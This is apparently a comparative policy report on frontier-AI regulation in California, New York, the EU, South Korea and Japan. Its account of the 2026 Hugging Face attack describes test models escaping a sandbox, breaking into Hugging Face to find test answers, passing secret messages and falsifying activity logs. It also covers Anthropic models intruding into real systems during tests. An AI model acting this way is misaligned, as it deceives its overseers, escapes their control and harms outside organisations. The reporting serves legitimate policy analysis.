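Newsom asked three people to lead the group: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution. The group published a draft in March 2025, collected comments and issued the final version on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular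 bill. It offered eight principles and summed up its approach as "trust but verify".

The reasoning starts from Collingridge's dilemma. Bommasani and colleagues suggested passing laws that produce more evidence while evidence is thin. Developers know the most about their own models, so the state can let them design their own safety measures. In return, they should publish what they do, and outsiders should be able to check it.

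To support this, the group looked at three older industries. The first was the internet, whose designers built it for a small community of trusted users. Researchers were warning about security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student's runaway program, the Morris worm, infected 5 to 10 percent of connected machines in a day. Officials prosecuted the student but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and these were very hard to remove by the time the internet became a commercial network.

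Tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was harmful, yet they publicly emphasized uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each pack, and weak federal law then displaced stronger state efforts. Lawsuits eventually exposed the facts, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years. Energy companies behaved similarly over climate change. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that independent assessment could have given legislators usable evidence decades earlier.

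These are all cases where the danger was real, and hindsight makes the right policy look obvious. Recombinant DNA is a counterexample, since the feared epidemic never came. The group said that AI companies may not share the motives of tobacco companies, and it added short examples of rules that worked well, such as building codes and seat belts. The argument for disclosure does not depend on AI being as harmful as cigarettes, because if frontier models turn out to be safe, honest test results should show that too.

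The group also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. This weakened the objection that the risks were hypothetical.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. In July, he rewrote it around the group's recommendations, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

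The statute defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

A large developer must publish a frontier framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it will do if so, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover models used internally, including the possibility that one will get around the company's oversight. The company chooses the framework's content but must then follow it. It can change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

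A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from human control.

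Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, including basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. In addition, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models. They do this every three months by default, though a developer can set another reasonable schedule (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).

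Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's parameters that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
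- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke the behavior

Members of the public can report incidents too. The California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law, so the public will see only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027. The emergency office may let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of the state's.

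The law's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. They can report a specific and substantial danger even if the company has broken no law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer in another department who found the same danger might not be protected unless the company had also broken the law, in which case California's general whistleblower law would apply.

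The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. The penalty applies to missing reports, false statements about catastrophic risk and failure to follow the published framework. For a company that barely meets the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

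CalCompute survived from SB 1047 only as a plan. A consortium must deliver a design by January 1, 2027, and the provisions depend on funding from the legislature. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an official list of reports agencies owe, showed none filed as of August 2026.

SB 53 adopts most of the working group's recommendations, though often in a weaker form. Disclosure of safety practices and testing became law almost intact. The law also requires incident reporting, but only for catastrophes and near-catastrophes, whereas the group had wanted to learn about harms that arise in ordinary use. The group wanted thresholds that could adapt over time, but the legislature only let a state department recommend new ones. The law's biggest omission is verification. The group had called for independent evaluation and for legal protection for outside researchers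 who test models. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that enforcement would depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble SB 53. They dropped the ban but kept a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53's and a dedicated enforcement office. The table gives the agreed terms.

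| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test for the main duties | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Required, with yearly outside audits | Describes the developer's "approach" | Describes measures "in detail" |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
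| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training computation cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois has since passed SB 315. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency official, told legislators in August 2026 that the New York and Illinois acts were "very similar" to SB 53. A company that complies in California will therefore have done much of the work needed to comply in the other two states. This weakens the complaint that states are creating a patchwork of rules, at least for this kind of law.

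### The first year

The first accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on such models to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing the model without them. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only when a model could also work independently for long periods, and its tests suggested this one could not. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

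This dispute shows a problem with letting companies write the rules that bind them. Vague promises are much safer for a developer than precise ones, which it can be caught breaking. New York's requirement to describe measures "in detail" may help, but only if its enforcement office is willing to reject a vague framework.

The larger test came in July, with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the hacking test. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the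 research nonprofit METR, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that some left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53, according to state officials. Nobody died or was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the models were taking part in an evaluation. The last reason is debatable, because the statute excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, not whether models would deceive OpenAI. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the deception would be reportable only if it demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgment first and has an obvious interest in the answer.

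Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, which is plausible because the bill's definition of a safety incident did not require anyone to be hurt. But having to report the attack within 72 hours would not have stopped it. The stronger argument for SB 1047 is that auditors might have noticed the weak sandbox, or the irregular activity that OpenAI had detected as early as May. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

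CalMatters' transcript of the August 10 hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), is the best source on how the law was working. Snow said the state had opened a secure portal for reports and had briefed developers on their duties after the summer's incidents. When asked whether any reports had arrived, he gave no number. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She also thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything the law would produce.

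Participants in the hearing tended to conflate two thresholds. Computation and revenue determine whether a company must publish a framework, while the harm involved determines whether it must report an incident. OpenAI evidently considers itself covered, since it told Fortune in February that it was complying. But without a count of reports, legislators cannot tell whether developers had no incidents to report or were failing to report them.

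Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, pointed to another gap. After the OpenAI attack, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. One of those models was not a frontier model. The harm in such cases may depend more on a model's tools and internet access than on how much computation was used to train it.

Some evidence suggests that frameworks affect what companies do. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on a new model, Astra, after the model reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. But companies had adopted such thresholds before SB 53, so the law may have had little to do with the pause. The law's cost is also hard to judge, because the largest developers were already publishing frameworks and test results voluntarily, and only what they have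 added since January 2026 counts as a cost of compliance.

By late August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, was asking California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment review of how to implement the law, treats SB 53 as a first step. It recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and increase the number of people who can evaluate models. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report, so the review is sympathetic to the approach. Its acknowledgment that SB 53 needs strengthening therefore carries more weight.

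### Paying someone to check

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills on verification. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates independent verification organizations, private bodies that the state will approve to assess AI systems for safety. The Assembly's privacy committee described them as "super-auditors" that can judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, sets up a public registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence and how they report findings.

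Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone, but SB 813 gives developers an incentive to go through verification. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court can consider that the developer went through verification, though this does not settle the case. The deadline for the approval criteria is May 1, 2027, and the registry starts in 2029, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). *California is deciding who may verify AI* gives January 2028 as the state's deadline for certifying the first verifiers. The proposed FRONTIER Act would license similar bodies nationally.

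The Hugging Face investigation suggests why the independence standards matter. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, and the model METR used came from the same family as those involved in the attack. OpenAI also limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. They still produced a detailed and critical account, which is a credit to both sides. But a verifier that depends on the developer for money, tools and permission is in a weak position when it finds something embarrassing, and SB 813 gives it no power to demand access from an unwilling company.

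The voluntary approach may not last long. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and draft tougher ones (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the results, released on November 18. The state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and prepare verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

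Outside audits and a shutdown capability were two of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, and the power to order a shutdown goes further than that bill did. These are still recommendations, and most would need legislation. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign it. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass. Urgent bills can take effect sooner but need a two-thirds vote, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would make audits mandatory in 2028 at the earliest.

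## The European Union: rules for general-purpose models

The European Union regulates many of the same developers as California but gives its officials much more power over them. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can demand access to a model, order its developer to reduce a risk, and take the model off the European market. The Commission has held these powers only since August 2, 2026, and it mostly asked questions in the first four months.

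### From regulating uses to regulating models

When the Commission proposed the act in April 2021, it organized the rules by use. It wanted to ban a few practices, such as social scoring, and set detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems that screen job applicants, grade exams or decide who gets credit. The Commission based this approach on EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a product against fixed requirements before selling it. The proposal did not mention general-purpose models.

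The AI Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents national governments. Both were still working on it when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The Council settled its position a week later and left most of the detail on general-purpose AI for the Commission to decide afterward. By June 2023, the Parliament had added duties for developers of foundation models to its version.

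That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing those duties with codes of conduct. France and Germany hoped their own developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would catch up with the Americans. In December 2023, the negotiators compromised by requiring all developers of general-purpose models to document them, but only developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks. These rules have applied since August 2, 2025, as DLA Piper notes, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

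The negotiators added the chapter without fully adapting the rest of the act to it. One result is a confusing definition of "serious incident". The act distinguishes a *model* from a *system*, which is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window. Developers of the most capable models have to report serious incidents, but the definition covers only incidents involving a system. It also requires that one of these things has already happened:

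- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

The 2021 proposal also covered incidents that "might have led" to harm, but the final text does not. The definition works reasonably well for an exam-grading tool, which causes harm when a school uses it, but badly for the theft of a model's parameters, which a regulator would want to know about long before anyone gets hurt.

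The act is also inconsistent about research. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a product goes on the market. Such exemptions are normal in product-safety law, since a faulty product in a laboratory can't harm customers. Yet Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that stem from a model's "development". The contradiction had little practical importance until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked outside organizations during tests.

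### Duties for every developer

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, images or video. That is a thousandth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the EU's basic duties apply to many more companies. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on these duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computation used in the original training.

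A developer must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, data, computation and energy use, and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The developer must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build products on it. Without that information, a company selling a hiring tool built on somebody else's model might be unable to meet its own duties under the act.

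The act imposes two copyright duties on developers. EU law lets companies copy publicly available works to train AI unless the owner has opted out in a way that software can read. Developers must have a policy for respecting these opt-outs, and the act's preamble extends this to training done outside Europe. They must also publish a summary of their training material on an official template, including a list of the main websites they collected text from. Rights holders wanted a list of individual works, which would have made it easier to sue.

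Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from the documentation duties, but not from the copyright duties. They lose the exemption if the model poses a systemic risk.

### Models with systemic risk

The act defines *systemic risk* as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could have a large effect on the EU market, public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. Unlike in California, a small company with such a model has the same duties as a large one.

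Developers of these models have four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack. California requires a developer to follow its own published plan, but the EU requires it to reduce the risk, so a company that followed its plan could still break EU law if the plan was inadequate.

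### The Code of Practice

The act sets out these duties in only a few lines and leaves "assess and mitigate" open to many readings. Legislators therefore provided for a code of practice to fill in the details. The AI Office chose 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. They published three drafts and took comments from about a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups. Campaigners complained that developers got separate workshops with the drafters. The final version came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties took effect.

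The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for managing risk, much as in California. It must consider at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model and harmful manipulation. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, but must send the AI Office a report defending that judgment when it releases a model. In most cases it must also bring in outside evaluators, which SB 53 does not require. The public sees less than in California, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where this helps assess or reduce the risk.

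The code also partly fixes the act's definition of a serious incident. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within 15. Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of a model's parameters, which the act's definition does not mention. This helps only with companies that sign, and a company could still argue that a voluntary code cannot extend a duty beyond the act's wording.

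Twenty-six companies had signed the code by August 1, 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no major Chinese developer signed. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act.

Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, and the Commission can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Signing protects a company less than following an official European technical standard would, because only the standard creates a "presumption of conformity", meaning that officials assume the company complies unless they can show otherwise.

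### Computation as a legal trigger

A compute threshold lets the Commission learn about a large model before it exists. Unlike the result of a capability test, the amount of compute used does not depend on the tester's skill. The threshold also exempts most small companies, since a training run of 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of dollars when legislators chose the number. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, defended compute thresholds on similar grounds in 2024, but only as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look.

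DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows what such a filter can miss. It used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the EU's threshold, yet the model competed with leading American ones on many tests. The problem grows as methods improve. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate held for the 28 months from August 2024, when the act entered into force, to December 2026, a developer could now match a 2024 model trained with 10^25 operations using about 9 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the threshold. The estimate is rough, but even a much slower rate would matter for a law meant to last decades.

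Computation used to run finished models, such as the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face, does not count toward the threshold. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work.

The threshold also covers models that are no longer especially capable. The act targets capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which developers now train with far more than 10^25 operations, so a model just above the threshold may be well behind them. Raising the threshold would free such models from the heavier duties but would also exempt more efficient and possibly dangerous ones. Lowering it would cover more of these efficient models but would also impose the duties on more of the less capable ones.

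Legislators expected some of this and let the Commission depart from the threshold in individual cases. It can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, based on criteria such as its test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. One criterion is a large effect on the market, which is presumed if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception, but the developer has to prove it.

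The Commission can also change the threshold without a new statute. The Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, and either can revoke the power. This is considerably faster than waiting for the legislature, as California must, and still leaves elected politicians with a veto.

Designation works better for efficient models because it is based on what they can do. But officials need evidence first, and by the time they have it, thousands of people may have downloaded the model. A simpler problem is that developers report their own figures. In November 2026 a group of nonprofits, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute.

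### The AI Office and the scientific panel

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the model chapter, so developers do not have to deal with 27 national regulators. The Commission starts by requesting documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model or hire independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then order the developer to comply with the act or reduce a serious risk, and it can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

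Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information or refusing access to a model. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel or change a fine.

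A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. The panel can issue a *qualified alert*, with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but has not been classified that way. The Commission can then decide whether to evaluate the model or designate it as posing systemic risk.

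The alerts are useful because outside researchers may notice a danger before officials do, particularly in a model that falls below the threshold. But the panel cannot order a company to hand over data, so it needs the AI Office's help to get any that is not public. The panel also works for the regulator, while the Office of Technology Assessment worked for Congress. A member of the European Parliament who wants a second opinion on the Commission's decisions would need other experts.

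### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, before most of the act applied, the Commission proposed to amend it. Technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and so were national regulators. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their official contact points, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Parliament approved the amendments in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, 2026, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*). The amendments entered into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

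The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays those rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It also softens a duty to train staff about AI. But it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has taken adequate precautions against such uses.

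The Omnibus left the timetable and threshold in the model chapter unchanged. Its one direct change to the chapter removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" across the EU. That power might have let the Commission apply the code to companies that had refused to sign. Without it, Meta can stay outside the code for as long as it can show that it complies some other way.

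A change elsewhere in the act may matter more. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For those systems, it can inspect a company's premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily revenue until the company cooperates. This puts a chatbot and its model under one regulator, but the definition of a serious incident still refers only to systems.

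The Omnibus also promises the AI Office "adequate resources", without specifying an amount. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before its new powers began.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. He saw this first-hand because his firm represents non-European developers in the EU. The requests included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. They went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright as well as safety, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en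 la Web.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, 高 reports. On September 11, after the summer's incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" that developers got their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not made this threat over specific incidents before.

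Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but officials found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

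Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Any investigation would have to address the act's exemption for research. Lawyers told reporters in October that the exemption covers testing, and therefore both companies' incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking suggest that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The word "development" in Article 55 supports that reading. The Commission's case would be stronger if any of the models were already on sale in Europe at the time, because Article 2 exempts only work done before a model reaches the market. If the courts side with the companies, the EU,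 like California, would have a law on frontier models that did not apply to the most serious known incident involving one.

Four months is a short time for a regulator to investigate a company, so the absence of fines is weak evidence of whether the act works. The AI Office's power to require answers to its questions is an advantage over California, where legislators could not find out whether the state had received any incident reports. The office has not published the answers it received.

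### The effect on European companies

In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the EU to pause much of the act for two years, including the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making it harder for European companies to compete as developers and users of AI. A start-up without the big legal department of a large American company may have to take engineers off its product to write documentation. Mistral nevertheless signed the Code of Practice the same month.

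Supporters of the act reply that the heaviest duties fall mostly on American and Chinese developers, because few European companies train models above 10^25 operations. Most European companies build on other developers' models and benefit from knowing how those models work. They can also complain to the AI Office if a developer withholds the required information. The November open letter argued that full enforcement would benefit European companies, though the groups behind it campaign for AI safety and do not represent industry.

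American companies were already well ahead in 2022, before the act passed, so it cannot explain why Europe fell behind. They had more private investment and much more computing power, a gap the EU is now trying to narrow with public money. The act could still slow Europe's recovery, and economic studies of earlier regulation give some reason to worry about small companies. But the costs differ greatly between the act's high-risk rules and its chapter on general-purpose models. Companies such as German manufacturers and French banks are affected much more by the high-risk rules, and they got most of the delay they wanted.

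## South Korea and Japan: laws that put promotion first

South Korea and Japan passed their AI laws mainly to promote AI. Neither country has a leading frontier developer, so both governments worry about falling behind as well as about harm from models built abroad. South Korea combined industrial support, binding duties and small fines in one statute, while Japan's law has no fines.

### What South Korea's act promotes

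South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Much of the act is about building up the industry. In the list of articles published by KLRI (2025), a government institute that translates Korean laws, 13 articles cover developing the technology and the industry, and six cover companies' duties.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires the government to draw up a national AI plan every three years, as The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* reported. The government also has to help companies get training data, support small firms and start-ups, attract experts and encourage data centers. The act leaves spending levels to the annual budget. For 2026 the government proposed 10.1 trillion won for AI (about $7 billion), roughly three times the 2025 figure.

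The act also gave a statutory basis to the country's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024. CAISI, its American counterpart, still lacks a statutory basis.

### Duties and fines

Under the act, an AI system is *high-impact* if it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of the listed fields. These fields include hiring, lending, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport and schools, according to the translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research center (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). A company that provides such a system must manage its risks, explain its results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. The company only has to "endeavor" to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, but public agencies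 must give priority to products that have been through an assessment.

Companies must also tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, and label what generative AI produces. Large foreign providers need a representative in South Korea. Unlike the EU, South Korea did not ban any uses of AI.

The duties most relevant to frontier models are in Article 32. They apply only if a system meets all three conditions in the enforcement decree, the regulation that fills in the act's details:

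- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology
- it could have broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights

The company must then find, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science minister. The EU imposes stricter duties starting at a tenth of that amount of computation.

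The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. California's SB 53 allows penalties about 50 times as large. A company can be fined directly for failing to give users advance notice, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. For most other violations, the science ministry would first order the company to correct the problem or suspend the service, and fine it only if it refused. Either step could cost a large developer far more than $20,300, which would give it a financial reason to refuse.

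The ministry is not yet using most of these powers. It announced a grace period of at least a year, which the Korean law firm Shin & Kim says covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines. The ministry will still investigate serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses. Because of the grace period, the lack of fines in 2026 is not evidence that companies are complying.

### Who the duties reach

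When the act took effect, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the conditions for the safety duties, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. But Park (2026), in the law review article *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, cites Epoch AI's estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10^26. The estimates are uncertain, but if they are right, both models were well above the threshold.

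The government must then have doubted the estimates or decided that the models failed one of the other two conditions. Both conditions are matters of judgment, and it would be odd to find that a leading model did not use state-of-the-art technology. Developers have released much more capable models since January, so the government would find it harder to give the same answer today.

Korean developers are much further from the threshold. A.X K1, a large model from SK Telecom, uses about 33 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

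6 × (3.3 × 10^10) × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

That is a fiftieth of the threshold. For now, the safety duties could fall only on foreign companies.

The rules for high-impact AI also cover few systems. After companies complained about overlapping rules, the ministry issued guidelines that narrowed the category. A hiring system, for example, counts only if it is fully automated. Park reports that, according to the ministry, few uses other than highly autonomous cars currently qualify. In the act's first year, most companies probably noticed only the rules on notices and labels.

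The ministry also narrowed the act by limiting who counts as a "user". Suppose one company develops a hiring tool, a second resells it, and a third uses it to screen job applicants. The EU's high-risk rules require the developer and the employer to protect the applicants. Under the Korean ministry's interpretation, the developer and the reseller have duties mainly toward the employer, which is the user. The applicant, who has the most to lose, is not a user. The ministry's guidelines recommend considering people like the applicant, but Park argues that this only adds to the confusion, since the act itself protects users.

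A lender that builds its own system could avoid the act's duties more easily. At a seminar in November, Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee said that a bank could claim to provide loans rather than AI. On that reading, the bank would have no duty to tell applicants that AI had assessed them, and they might never know there was a decision to challenge. Kang argued that the act should rule out this reading, but did not claim that it was correct, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

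### Japan's law without fines

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion act in May 2025 after considering it for about three months. The Cabinet Office said the law was needed because the country was lagging in developing and using AI and many citizens were worried about AI.

The act set up an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister heads and every other cabinet minister joins as a member. The headquarters' job is to draw up a basic plan for AI research and use, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). The government must also widen access to computing facilities and data, train specialists, and write guidelines in line with international norms.

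Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), in the official English text from Japanese Law Translation, places only one firm duty on companies. Under Article 7, businesses that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures. The Act has no penalty for refusing and no compute threshold.

Article 16 directs the government to analyze cases in which improper development or use of AI has violated people's rights. The government can then give companies guidance, advice or information. Officials presented this as a way to investigate serious cases and name the companies responsible, but the article does not explicitly mention naming anyone and gives officials no power to seize documents or enter premises.

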